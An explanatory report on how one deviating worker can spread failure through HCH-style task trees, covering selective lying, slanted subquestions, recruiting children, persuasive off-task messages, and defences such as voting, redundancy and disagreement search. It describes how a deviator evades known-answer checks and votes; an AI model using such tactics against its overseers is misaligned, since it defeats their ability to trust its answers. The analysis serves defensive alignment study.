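# How one deviating worker can spread failure through a tree of delegated tasks

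## Task trees and what a single worker can do in one

A task tree is a way of answering a question that is too big for one person. Whoever receives the question splits it into subquestions and hands each to somebody else, who may split it again, until the pieces are small enough to answer directly. Each person then combines the answers they get back into an answer to their own question and passes it up. Most large organisations work roughly like this. Researchers who want trustworthy answers from AI systems have also studied task trees in theory, asking how much a crowd of ordinary thinkers could work out if each had a few minutes and nobody saw the whole problem. That theory usually assumes that everyone in the tree does the job they are given, and this report examines what happens when one person does not.

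The person at the top, who gives the final answer, is the root. A worker who delegates nothing is a leaf. Anyone who asks a subquestion is the parent of the worker who receives it, and that worker is the child. The branching b, which is the number of subquestions each worker who delegates asks, and the depth d, which is the number of levels below the root, determine the tree's shape. A full tree has 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ workers.

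Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments on splitting up tasks. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker has 15 minutes and a workspace containing the question, the subquestions asked so far with their answers, and the reply. The job ends when the worker sends the reply. To work out 351 × 5,019, the worker might ask one person for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add the two results.

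The worker does not see what the parent's other children are doing, and it sees the parent's question only if the parent quoted it. It receives answers to its own subtasks without the reasoning behind them. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as building solutions from "mostly context-free contributions" by people "who don't know the big picture".

In the idealised tree, answers to subquestions come back instantly. Real people take time to answer, and Ought considers three ways to handle the wait. Stopping the clock while the same worker waits gives them extra time to think, which defeats the time limit. Having the worker write a simple rule in advance for combining the answers restricts what they can do with those answers. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a new person continue from the notes in the workspace. A single "worker" is then several people in turn, and someone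 with bad intentions might take only one of the turns.

### HCH, and the stronger version

The best-known task tree is one in which every worker is the same person. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018; first published in January 2016) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

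People often want to say that a system should do what a person would want on reflection, but this is hard to define. Christiano proposed HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he added that it had plenty of problems. Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, explains that HCH tries to capture what someone would conclude about a topic given any amount of time, with each copy of the person making partial progress and passing it to the next. HCH serves as a reference point for iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI in which many copies of an assistant work together and developers train a new, stronger assistant from the group. Zhu warns against reading the tree too literally there, since the trained assistant need not think in anything like a tree.

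Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how the process ever stops, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, every copy will do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's strategy. If he passes the question on unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody does any work. But if he answers what he can and splits only what he can't, the process should end. To prove a conjecture, he might ask for three lemmas that would settle it, and the copy who gets the first lemma might ask for three smaller ones.

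If the chain of questions never ends, the definition does not specify a single process. The commenter cousin_it gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Every copy would then be imitating Hugh correctly. Christiano agreed that such solutions can exist and that ruling them out would take work. A tree of fixed depth removes the circularity, because the workers at its leaves have nobody to consult, but an answer could still make its reader repeat it.

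People disagree about how much such a tree could achieve. cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each worker has one day and can ask ten questions, which comes to about 1.1 billion workers. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could refer to material without copying it out, but said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted it, because a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Christiano also thought that when people build approximations of HCH, a wary human makes the system weaker but probably keeps it closer to what that human wants. This is a practical problem for a tree with a bad worker in it, because a parent who doubts every answer loses most of the benefit of asking.

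In the basic version, often called weak HCH, a parent asks a child one question and gets one answer. Strong HCH allows a conversation. As Ought describes it, a parent creates a child who has read nothing, sends a message, and gets back a reply and a pointer to the child as they are after the exchange. A pointer is a reference that a worker can open or pass on unopened. The parent can use the new pointer to ask a follow-up question, or return to an earlier one and ask something else as if the exchange had never happened. Messages can also include pointers to workers, so a parent can put one child in touch with another.

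Zhu describes strong HCH more broadly, with workers who talk to each other directly and share an external memory. He notes that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. Below, "HCH" means the basic version unless preceded by "strong".

In theory, the two versions differ greatly in power. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that the basic version can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows at most exponentially with the length of the input. The workers trace the computer's run one step at a time. To find the machine's state after step i, a worker asks for its state after step i − 1 and for the nearby symbols on its tape, then applies one rule. Each question must include a step number, but even an exponentially large number is short enough to write out. For strong HCH, the same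 post lists the class R, which contains every problem a computer can solve in finite time, however long. These results assume that the workers follow the procedure. If one worker gives a false report of the state after step i − 1, the worker computing step i will use it, and the error can spread to the top of the tree.

### Thirteen people and a bus contract

As a running example, suppose a town has to decide whether to renew its contract with a bus company. One person, the root, will give the recommendation. The root asks three people a question each, and each of them asks three more people, so b = 3, d = 2 and the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 workers.

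| Question for the middle worker | Questions for that worker's three leaves |
|---|---|
| Has the company kept to the contract? | How often did buses run late? What did safety inspections find? What did passengers complain about? |
| Would renewal cost more than a change? | What would the company charge? What would other operators charge? What would the changeover cost? |
| Who would gain or lose from a change? | Who uses the buses, and for what? Which routes might a new operator drop? What would happen to the drivers? |

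Twelve of the thirteen try to answer the question they received, but the other privately wants the company to keep its contract. That person may be anywhere in the tree, and much of what follows depends on their position.

A deviating worker acts on their own aims or judgements instead of the assigned task, which is different from making a mistake. Say the company wants £2.4 million a year and the cheapest rival would charge £2.1 million. A careless leaf who looks up the rival's price may write £1.2 million or £21 million. The mistake could favour either side, and the parent would probably query £21 million because it is so odd. A deviating leaf reports £2.5 million, perhaps by adding the lease on a depot that the rival may not need. That figure is plausible and just high enough to make the company's price look lower than the rival's.

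A deviator chooses where to be wrong as well as how. This weakens the common safeguard of testing workers on questions with known answers. A worker who gets one question in ten wrong has about a 12 per cent chance of answering twenty such questions correctly (0.9²⁰), but a worker who is dishonest only about bus contracts passes all twenty if none of them concerns bus contracts. Averaging answers has the same weakness, because deliberate errors need not cancel out as honest errors in opposite directions tend to.

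Narrow questions also handicap a deviating worker, because they hide the overall task from everyone. A leaf worker who has to find out what other operators charge can guess what the figure is for, but one who has to count the people over seventy living near one of the routes may have no idea which number would help the company. Ought considers a command that would display the whole tree for inspection, because a computation can fail even though no single step looks wrong to the person taking it. The command would help an honest worker trace a failure, but it would also show a deviating worker which answers matter.

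Trees can fail without a deviator. Zhu gives the example of a group whose goal is to raise YouTube's revenue. One team proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal, and a second team, which doesn't know what the subgoal is for, competently achieves it by counting every view three times. Nobody in the group has a private aim, and better communication would probably fix the problem. A deviator, however, could use better communication for their own purposes.

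### Two kinds of message, three routes

A worker inside the tree can only write answers, which go to its parent, and subquestions, which go to its children. Declining to answer counts as an answer, and Vaniver's version of HCH allows for it by including copies who report that they could not make progress.

The first way failure can spread is therefore up the tree, through the answer a deviator sends its parent. The deviator can send a false answer, like the £2.5 million, and rely on the parent to build it into something larger. It can also ignore the question and use its answer to try to persuade the parent of something else, but that message gets further only if the parent decides to pass it on. The root's response is the overall result, so if that response is wrong, the result is wrong. Ought notes that a wrong response from an intermediate worker can also spoil the overall result if those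 who use it are not careful enough.

The second route is downward, through the subquestions a worker writes for its children. A middle worker who wants the contract kept may be able to mislead the root without lying, by asking the leaves slanted questions, such as what went wrong in towns that changed operator, and reporting their honest replies. A bolder deviator may try to recruit a child by writing a subquestion meant to persuade it to pursue the deviator's aim as well. If the tree continues below that child, the child can then try to recruit its own children.

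One person can start either of these routes, but the third requires at least two people acting together against the task. In the basic tree, workers on different branches can't communicate directly, so any message between them must pass through an ancestor they share. For instance, the root might quote the cost worker's answer in a later question to the passenger worker. People who know each other outside the tree can get around this restriction, as can copies of one person, who may arrive at the same plan separately because they reason in the same way.

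A worker's position in the tree determines whether they can send things up, down or both. In the bus tree, a leaf has two people above, the parent and the root, and nobody below. A middle worker has one above and three below, and the root has all twelve others below. A randomly chosen deviator has a 9 in 13 chance of being a leaf, who can only send things up. In a tree of the same depth with ten subquestions per worker, 100 of the 111 workers are leaves. Wide trees thus leave most workers with no one below them to recruit, but they also give each parent more answers to check in the same 15 minutes.

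### What changes from case to case

Whether the workers are copies or different people matters most. In HCH they are copies, so two workers who read the same text will respond in the same way, and asking the question a second time provides no check. One copy can deviate alone only if something in its question triggers it, which could happen even if Hugh means well. In real groups, Ought points out, workers differ in background knowledge, motivation and ability. It suggests evaluating some contributions in depth to decide what reward each deserves. When the workers are different people, one can deviate while the rest stay honest, and a second opinion is useful. The thirteen in the bus example are different people unless they are described as copies.

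The basic tree also assumes that each question goes to someone who has seen nothing before it, so a deviator cannot build up trust over several exchanges or try a second argument when the first one fails. The parent also cannot question the child about a suspicious answer. Strong HCH lets both do more, but only the parent can return the child to an earlier state, ask a different question and compare the replies. Real people cannot forget on request, so Ought instead hands the record of the conversation to somebody new, who may not share the first person's aims.

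Message length can also vary. A one-line limit leaves little room for persuasion or for a proper explanation. Without pointers, a tree with this limit cannot sort a list of a million items, because nobody could write the list into the first question. Ought's pointers solve this by letting a worker pass on a whole book unread or open it a few sentences at a time. A deviator could also use a pointer to attach a long argument to a short answer, and the parent would have to decide whether to open it.

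## A false answer, and three workers who vote on it

A false answer from a leaf changes the final result only if every worker above the leaf builds it into their own answer. Whether they do depends largely on the combining rule, which is how a parent turns its children's answers into its own. The rules for yes-or-no answers are the easiest to study. Suppose each of the nine leaves in the bus tree reports whether their evidence favours changing operator. Each middle worker turns three reports into one, and the root turns the three middle reports into a decision. The deviating worker wants the answer to be no so that the company keeps its contract.

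### When one lie reaches the root

When a rule requires unanimity, a deviator's power depends on which outcome is the default. A cautious town might change operator only if every report is yes. One leaf can then always keep the company in place, because a single no makes its parent answer no, which makes the root answer no. The deviator can do this without help and without knowing what anyone else has found. If the town instead renews only when all nine reports favour renewal, a deviator who wants renewal can't bring it about alone, since any honest leaf can stop it.

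A lone liar who blocks a change alters the result only if all eight honest leaves say yes. If each honest leaf is as likely to say yes as no, that happens in only one case out of 256, and in the other cases the change would have failed anyway. But if the evidence for a change is strong, and each honest leaf says yes 95 per cent of the time, it happens in about 66 per cent of cases (0.95⁸). A unanimity rule therefore gives a liar the most influence when the evidence for a change is strongest.

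Majority voting can instead stop a false answer from spreading. Suppose each middle worker reports what most of their leaves said, and the root does the same with the middle workers. If the other eight leaves all say yes, a leaf that falsely says no is outvoted two to one by its siblings. A middle worker who ignores their leaves and reports no is outvoted two to one at the root. A lie can change the result only when honest workers disagree. If each of the other leaves is equally likely to say yes or no, the liar's two siblings disagree half the time, and so do the other two middle workers. The lying leaf then decides the result with probability 1/4, and a lying middle worker decides it with probability 1/2.

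| Position of the deviator | All other leaves agree | Other leaves evenly split at random | Each other leaf says yes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 0% | 25% | about 1% |
| Middle worker | 0% | 50% | about 5% |
| Root | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the evenly split case, each further level halves a leaf's influence, but in a tree this small the layers themselves cause little of that reduction. If all nine leaves voted in a single ballot, one leaf would decide the result only when the other eight split four against four, which happens 27 per cent of the time.

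Layers matter more when several leaves lie. Liars need five votes to win a single ballot of nine, but only four in the tree, because two liars under each of two middle workers can decide both of those workers' answers, and therefore the root's, against five honest leaves. Only 27 of the 126 ways of choosing four leaves from nine place the liars like this, so four liars scattered at random would beat unanimous honest leaves about 21 per cent of the time. The share of leaves that liars need also falls as the tree gets deeper, to 8 of 27 at depth three and 1,024 of 59,049, or less than 2 per cent, at depth ten.

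The workers in the bus tree don't all vote on the same question, though. The three leaves under the cost worker each answer a different one, and the cost worker combines their answers in a sum. If the company charges £2.4 million a year, the cheapest rival charges £2.1 million and the changeover costs the equivalent of £100,000 a year, changing operator saves £200,000 a year. If the leaf who looks up rival prices falsely reports £2.5 million, changing operator appears to cost £200,000 a year more, and the cost worker honestly reports the opposite of the truth. The other two leaves can't outvote the lie, because nobody asked them about rival prices. This leaf therefore has as much influence as a middle worker. If the root takes a majority vote and each report is equally likely to go either way, the lie decides the contract half the time instead of a quarter.

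The cost worker could protect the sum by asking three people for the rival's price. If two say £2.1 million and one says £2.5 million, the middle figure is still £2.1 million. The average would be £2.23 million, and a larger false figure would push it higher, so the choice of rule matters. Both rules need several people to answer the same question, and the town has to pay for them.

### How failures build up

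Christiano raised the same problem for trees much larger than thirteen people. Splitting a task among many workers makes the group more capable than any member, but it also gives the group more ways to fail. Suppose a task has ten parts, each part goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one bad part ruins the whole. The group then fails 9.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A larger group made up of ten such groups fails 63 per cent of the time, and a group made up of ten of those larger groups almost always fails.

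A very small failure rate only delays this. If each worker delegates to ten others, workers that fail once in a million times also give a 63 per cent chance of failure after six levels. Christiano thought such cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful and trustworthy system out of weak and trustworthy ones.

The assumption that one bad part ruins the whole is pessimistic. It fits a town that requires nine yeses and a leaf who wants a no, but it doesn't fit repeated majority voting. Some uses of a tree dilute a failure even without a vote. In Christiano's example, developers use an overseer's judgements only as a score for training an AI system. If the overseer fails 1 per cent of the time, the average score moves by only 0.01, and a system trained on that average should still avoid highly undesirable actions. The danger is greatest when workers act directly on each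 answer they receive, as the cost worker did.

### Three proposals and a vote

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several usually trustworthy workers into a group that fails less often than a single worker. He writes ε for the chance that a worker is bad. One can think of each worker as a random draw that yields an adversary with probability ε and otherwise a worker who behaves well on every question. The goal is to combine such draws into a group whose chance of failure is much smaller than ε. The group can include any number of workers and take longer than any of them would alone.

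For a single decision, the organiser draws three workers independently. They talk, and each proposes an answer. Then they hold an approval vote, in which each worker may approve any number of the three proposals. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.

If all three are honest, the result is fine. Two or three of them are bad with a probability of about 3ε², which is 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent, and Christiano treats that case as lost. The vote matters when exactly one worker is bad, which has a probability of about 3ε. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, worked out that the three must then end up with an honest proposal more than two-thirds of the time to be more reliable than one worker. If they picked a proposal at random, they would pick the bad one a third of the time, and a third of 3ε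 is ε, the same failure rate as for one worker.

Two honest workers, Ann and Ben, can outvote a deviator, Carl, if they recognise each other's proposals as good. If Ann and Ben each approve both honest proposals, those proposals get at least two approvals each, while Carl's gets only his own. If they can't judge each other's work and each approves only their own, all three proposals tie with one approval, and the random draw gives Carl's a one-in-three chance of winning.

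Cases between these extremes depend on r, the chance that Carl's proposal wins when he is the only bad worker. The group fails with probability of roughly 3rε + 3ε². With perfect recognition, r is zero, and a failure rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent. If Carl wins one time in ten, it falls only to about 0.33 per cent, and almost all the remaining failures come from groups with a single liar. Christiano expected real workers to be closer to this second case, since they would sometimes fail to agree or miss a bad proposal. Their failure rate would shrink by a constant factor, which he hoped would be large, instead of falling towards ε².

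### What the honest workers have to manage

Engineers had long used triple redundancy to protect computers from faulty parts. As R. E. Lyons explained, the three units always produce a clear majority because each gives a binary output and their number is odd. Agreement on a rival's price is nearly as easy to recognize, because two honest workers who look it up should find the same figure. But a question such as who would gain or lose from a new operator has many good answers. One honest worker might focus on schoolchildren and another on hospital visits, and neither answer would obviously support the other.

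Christiano shows with an example that voting can't help if honest workers have no way to settle on one good answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each worker picks among the hundred at random. If the workers with good answers can't agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the other 99, and no amount of voting brings the failure rate below 1 per cent. The conversation before the vote is meant to prevent this. Ann and Ben each have to see not only why their own answer is acceptable, but also why the other's is and Carl's isn't.

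The workers' abilities also have to be roughly equal. Christiano's extreme case is a discussion between two humans and a malicious superintelligence, which would probably get its way even when wrong. A smaller advantage can still do damage, even when Carl's own proposal has no chance. If Ann's and Ben's proposals have two approvals each, Carl can make either one win by approving it. If he has noticed a flaw in one of them that Ann and Ben missed, he can choose the flawed one. Honest workers as able as Carl can counter this by preferring the better proposal themselves, but Ann and Ben can't if they are unable to see the flaw.

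Voting can then make subtle failures more common. If a single worker deviates with probability ε, a group of three includes at least one deviator with probability about 3ε. If Carl is clever enough to cause a subtle failure whenever he is in the group, the group suffers them about three times as often as a single worker would.

Arguing also takes time. In ordinary redundant computing, three machines use three times the resources of one, but each does the same job as before. Here each worker also has to explain a proposal and criticise two others, so somebody with 15 minutes in total may have only eight left for the question itself. The vote therefore makes the group more reliable but less capable, and Christiano didn't know whether extra workers could make up for the loss.

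### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

So far the three workers have made one decision. They can't simply vote separately on each decision in a series. Suppose the town has decided to change operator and asks Ann, Ben and Carl to manage the changeover. Each plans the whole year and proposes a first step that fits that plan. Ann, for instance, would begin by leasing a depot, because her plan depends on running the routes from the north side of town. If the group picks Ann's first step, it has in effect picked her to direct the later steps too, since only she knows what should follow.

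This is no problem as long as Ann is honest. But the group depends on her, because Ben and Carl never fully understood the plan. If she turns out to be the bad worker, or stops working properly in the third month, they can't continue it.

Christiano's solution requires workers to do more than recognise good answers. The three must be able to build a shared understanding of the task that is as useful as any private understanding one of them could form, so that the others can continue when one fails. It would also be enough if any two could build such an understanding together, provided the third could judge between them after a later failure. Ought handles long tasks by having a new person continue from notes in the workspace, which gives workers some reason to write down their plans. But this doesn't ensure that the notes are good enough, and a deviating worker who writes them can leave out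 anything that would expose the deviation.

### Whether voting can keep up with the tree

In a tree that splits tasks and votes on the results, splitting raises the failure rate at each level and voting lowers it. Christiano gives a general condition for the effect of voting to outweigh that of splitting, but no figures. The figures that follow are illustrative and are not his.

Suppose each task has ten parts, and the group that combines them fails if any part is bad. If each part fails with probability ε, the group fails with probability of about 10ε. Now suppose three independent groups each do the whole task and vote, and the honest groups always recognize when their answers agree. The vote fails only when two or more groups fail, which has a probability of about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². This becomes the failure probability of each part at the next level up, where the same calculation applies.

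| Failure rate of a single part at the bottom | After one level | After two levels | After three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, no voting | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1%, three groups vote | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| 1%, no voting | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1%, three groups vote | 2.6% | 13% | 86% |

Voting nearly eliminates failure in one tree but only postpones it in the other, because their values of ε fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The threshold is where 300ε² equals ε, at 1/300 or about 0.33 per cent (about 0.35 per cent without the rounding in the formula). Reliability improves with each level up the tree if ε starts below the threshold, and worsens if it starts above. For a task with b parts, the threshold is approximately 1/(3b²), which is about 4 per cent with three parts per task, as in the bus tree, and about 0.003 per cent with a hundred. Wide trees therefore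 need much more reliable workers at the bottom, if one bad part is enough to ruin a task.

An organiser can reduce failures without adding people by holding the first vote before anyone combines the answers. Thirty workers can form three groups of ten that vote at the end, or they can answer ten questions in threes and vote on each answer. In the second arrangement, each answer fails with probability 3ε² and the whole group with probability about 30ε². If each worker fails 1 per cent of the time, the group fails 0.3 per cent of the time instead of 2.6 per cent. The dividing line for the bottom workers also rises to a little over 3 per cent. Christiano's code for the scheme also runs the vote immediately before the step that splits the task.

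These results assume perfect recognition and are sensitive to that assumption. If a lone bad group wins the vote with probability r, the failure rate after one level is about 30rε + 300ε². When r is more than 1/30, the first term alone is larger than ε, so failure grows at every level however reliable the workers are to begin with. If r is 1/10, a single vote cuts the failure rate only to three-tenths of what it was, which can't offset a tenfold rise. Two rounds of voting, with nine groups, cut it to nine-hundredths, which is just enough to offset the rise if the second round works as well as the first.

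Each extra round also makes the group less capable, and Christiano's general condition accounts for this. Suppose a vote makes failure R times rarer and loses Δ of capability, while splitting the task makes failure R′ times more common and gains Δ′. Alternating the two is worthwhile if Δ′/log R′ is greater than Δ/log R, that is, if the group gains more capability for a given loss of reliability than it loses by restoring that reliability. In the example, R′ is 10 and R is about 3.3, so splitting the task would have to gain more than about 1.9 times as much capability as a vote loses.

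If voting reduces failure faster than in proportion to ε, as it does with perfect recognition, this balance isn't a problem for workers who are reliable enough to start with. A fixed number of splitting steps restores the capability lost in a vote, and those steps multiply ε by a fixed factor. When ε is small enough, the vote reduces it by more than that factor. With imperfect recognition, whether the vote reduces ε by enough depends on the actual numbers, and Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

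### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) studied a closely related question about machines. He imagined a network of simple components, each of which gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. In a long chain of such components, errors accumulate until the output is unrelated to the input. He asked whether a suitable design could prevent this.

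His basic component takes three inputs and outputs the majority value. Let η be the chance that any one input is wrong, and ε the chance that the component itself misfires. If the three inputs carry different information, the best general guarantee is that the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η, which is always worse than η. If the inputs are three independent copies of the same signal, the output is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong or the component misfires, so the bound becomes ε + 3η², which can be smaller than η. For the cost worker in the bus tree, the first bound applies when its three leaves answer different questions, and the second applies when three people independently look up the same price.

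Von Neumann therefore ran every computation in triplicate and took the majority result. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) describes his design as alternating between levels that compute and levels that correct errors. Von Neumann proved that this keeps errors under control if each component fails less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Holding the final error at 2 per cent requires components that fail no more than about 0.41 per cent of the time.

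He also found that the method stops working if a three-input component fails one time in six or more. Its output is then less reliable than its inputs, even when all three should agree, and repeated voting brings the result closer to a coin toss. Evans and Schulman report that Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that one in six is the exact limit for any tree-shaped network of three-input components. Evans and Schulman extended the result to larger odd numbers of inputs. By their formula, the limit is about 23 per cent for five inputs and 27 per cent for seven. "Reliable" here means only that the output is right more often than wrong by some fixed margin, however large the network.

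These limits are not directly comparable with the 0.33 per cent above, because von Neumann let every component fail, including the ones that take the vote, while the calculation for the tree of tens let only the bottom workers fail. That calculation leaves out a difficulty that Shannon (1958) described in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*. The parts that take the majority vote are also unreliable, so one would need votes on the votes. Shannon compared this to the old question "Who will watch the watchman".

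However many workers vote lower in a task tree, one worker at the root writes the final answer, and if that worker deviates, the votes have achieved nothing. Von Neumann noted the same limit for his machines, whose output can't be more reliable than their last component. In the table above, three levels of voting bring the failure rate down to 0.00002 per cent. But if the root is a single worker from the same pool, with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the whole tree fails at least 0.1 per cent of the time.

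Von Neumann avoided the floor by not reducing the answer to a single signal. In his method, called multiplexing, a bundle of many lines carries each message, and the message counts as a yes if nearly all the lines carry a yes. With enough lines, the final error can be as small as one likes. Shannon quotes an example in which components that fail once in 200 operations make a unit that fails with probability 10⁻²⁰, but the unit needs 60,000 times as many components. For a town, this would mean a large committee at the top and large committees at every step below.

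Tripling also requires many more workers. Von Neumann's network needs about 3^d times as many components, where d is its depth, and he called this impractical. In the bus tree, giving every subquestion to three people takes nine middle workers and 81 leaves, which with the root makes 91 people instead of 13. At ten levels, the factor would be 59,049.

A bigger difference between his components and people is that the components fail at random. This matters less than one might expect on yes-or-no questions, because a majority rule can't do worse with a malicious worker in a given position than with one who is always wrong, and the formula 3η² already allows for two wrong answers out of three. But a deviator who can choose a position can do more damage. Against honest leaves who all agree, four liars placed at random among nine leaves succeed 21 per cent of the time, while four who choose their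 places succeed every time. An organiser can remove that choice by assigning people to questions by lot after they have joined.

The formulas also require failures to be independent. Von Neumann assumed this for simplicity, but admitted that dependent errors would be more realistic. Copies of one person can fail together, and if three workers always do, a vote among them fails as often as one worker would alone.

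### Questions on which most workers fail

Shah raised a more basic doubt about the model in a comment on Christiano's proposal. The scheme seems to require that a worker has a small chance of failing on any question. If workers usually fail on some questions, voting makes failure on those questions more likely. When 60 per cent of workers get a question wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time. When 90 per cent get it wrong, the majority is wrong about 97 per cent of the time.

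Shah saw that Christiano treats such questions separately, under security amplification, which aims to make it harder to find inputs that cause a group to misbehave. He concluded that reliability amplification must instead be about the chance that a worker becomes incorrigible, meaning that they no longer accept correction or try to help the people they work for. On this reading, the failure comes from the worker's motives rather than the question. It also explains why one bad part would ruin the whole, since a deliberation can't be trusted to serve its purpose when part of it is working against that purpose.

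But then Shah couldn't see where the failures come from. He expected a worker to become incorrigible in response to something they had read. If the questions are so small and simple that none could have this effect, the worker should never fail, and there is no ε to reduce. If some questions could have it, the chance of failure should vary between questions and be close to certainty for the worst. He also asked whether reliability amplification would be unnecessary if other methods for preventing worst-case behaviour worked perfectly.

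Christiano's definition makes failure all-or-nothing. A benign worker must be benign on every input, and ε is the chance of drawing a worker who isn't. Shah's question is a strong one because this is hard to picture when the workers are copies of one person. It is easier to picture with thirteen different people, who have their own aims. If one person in a hundred in the town would lie to protect the bus company, drawing three people by lot and letting them vote addresses exactly the risk Christiano describes.

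Even then, Shah's point affects how an organiser should measure ε. The figure of one in a hundred may hold for the whole town but be badly wrong for a particular subquestion. The drivers, their managers and their union know most about what would happen to the drivers, and perhaps six in ten of them would slant their answers to save the contract. Asking three of them and taking the majority answer makes a slanted answer slightly more likely than asking one. The vote helps only if most of the people who could answer that subquestion would do so honestly, and an organiser may learn little about that from their record on other questions.

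### Finding the lie by comparing two trees

Voting is meant to keep a false answer from spreading, but it doesn't identify who gave it. Another approach is to run the task twice and, if the results differ, trace the difference down to where it began. This idea grew out of a problem about machines that predict human answers. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers n predictors, of which one is good and the rest may be arbitrarily evil, when nobody knows which is which. It refines Christiano's suggestion of finding questions on which the predictors disagree and asking the human those questions.

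A tree contains far too many questions to compare them all, but a discussion of how to apply the idea to trees produced a simple search method. Each worker who receives a question X either answers it or writes two further questions, Y and Z. One worker answers Y. Another receives Z together with the answer to Y, and their reply becomes the answer to X. The search for a disagreement between two predictors starts at the root. If they agree on the final answer, the search ends. If they disagree, the next step is to check whether they also disagree about what the root worker would do with X. If they do, this is the disagreement to resolve, and a real human can settle it. If they don't, the next step is to compare their answers to Y. If those differ, the search moves down to Y and starts again. If they agree on Y as well, their answers to Z must differ, so the search moves there.

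The search follows a single path down from the root, so it takes few steps even in a very large tree. The tree of 1.1 billion workers, with ten subquestions each, has nine levels below the root. The search compares at most ten pairs of answers at each level, or 90 in total, and also checks what each worker along the path did.

For the bus contract, the town could put two sets of thirteen people to work on the same questions. One root recommends keeping the company and the other recommends a change. The two sets agree about whether the company kept to its contract and about who would gain or lose, but their cost workers disagree. The leaves under the cost workers agree about the company's price and the changeover, but one reports £2.5 million for the cheapest rival and the other reports £2.1 million. After seven comparisons, the town has one fact to check, which it can do by telephoning the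 rival. If all three pairs of leaves had agreed, one of the cost workers must have mishandled good answers.

The search misses a lie that doesn't affect the final answer. Such a lie does no harm at the time, but the liar stays in place and can lie again. The search also fails if both trees contain the same lie, or if nobody can safely look at the disputed question. In the discussion of the method, one participant worried that a large tree might contain questions that are unsafe to show a real person. Another replied that if a question is unsafe to ask directly, most ways of asking it inside the tree would be unsafe too. The first participant withdrew the complaint but still thought it would be hard to find troublesome questions in advance, because the search starts only when two trees already disagree.

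The comparison is also less conclusive with real people than with predictors. Two predictors of the same person should give the same output, so if they differ, at least one is wrong. But two honest cost workers may split their question differently, and then there are no matching leaves below them to compare. Two honest leaves may also get different quotations from the same rival on different days. To keep the trees comparable, the town would have to fix the subquestions beforehand. Even then, the search would only find a disagreement, which the town would have to investigate before accusing anybody.

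## A persuasive message sent up in place of an answer

A worker who wants to change the outcome can send up a persuasive message instead of an answer. In August 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a worker far down an HCH tree who ignores the task, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and then gives an argument. The parent has to decide whether to pass this on. If the parent does, the grandparent faces the same decision, and so on up to the root.

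Suppose the leaf in the bus tree assigned to find out what passengers complained about ignores the question and reports instead that the cheapest rival is close to bankruptcy, that a town which signs with it may have no buses by spring, and that whoever decides on the contract must hear this today. The leaf wants the company to stay, and its only evidence is a rumour.

A persuasive message is easier to notice than a false price because it doesn't answer the question. But it can do more damage if no one catches it. A false no is only one vote among three, and a false £2.5 million is only one figure in a sum, whereas a root who believes that the rival is about to collapse may disregard the other eight leaves.

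The middle worker has some reason to forward it. They were asked whether the company kept to its contract, so they know nothing about the rival's finances and have little time to find out. Withholding a true warning seems worse than passing on a false one, and the root is probably in a better position to check. But the root may trust the claim more because one careful reader has already let it through. In a taller tree, each reader below the root can leave the checking to the next one up.

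### One message and many

The pass-on probability f is the chance that a parent forwards an off-task message from a child. The root forwards a message by including it in the final answer. If f is the same at every level and each parent decides independently, a message from a leaf at depth d reaches the final answer with probability f^d. When f is 0.5, that probability is 25 per cent in the bus tree, 1.6 per cent at depth six and 0.02 per cent at depth twelve.

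Depth therefore protects a tree well against a single persuasive message, but much less well against a wrong figure in a sum, because honest workers can pass that figure up any number of levels without needing to be persuaded.

The result changes when many leaves write such messages. A full tree has bᵈ leaves, so if a fraction p of them each write one, there are pbᵈ messages, and the expected number that reach the top is p(bf)ᵈ. Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by b, but it also adds a reader that each message must get past, which multiplies the message's chance of reaching the top by f. If bf is greater than 1, the expected number therefore grows with depth. The table uses b = 4, f = 0.5 and p = 0.001.

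| Depth | Messages written | Chance that a given message arrives | Expected arrivals | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.1 | 1.6% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 9 | 262 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 12 | 16,777 | 0.02% | 4.1 | 98% |

These figures count only the leaves. If workers higher up write off-task messages at the same rate, the expected number of arrivals roughly doubles.

The threshold is f = 1/b. To keep arrivals from growing with depth, parents who ask three questions each, as in the bus tree, have to reject more than two-thirds of the off-task messages they receive, and parents who ask ten have to reject more than nine-tenths. Parents in a wider tree therefore have to be stricter, even though each has more answers to read.

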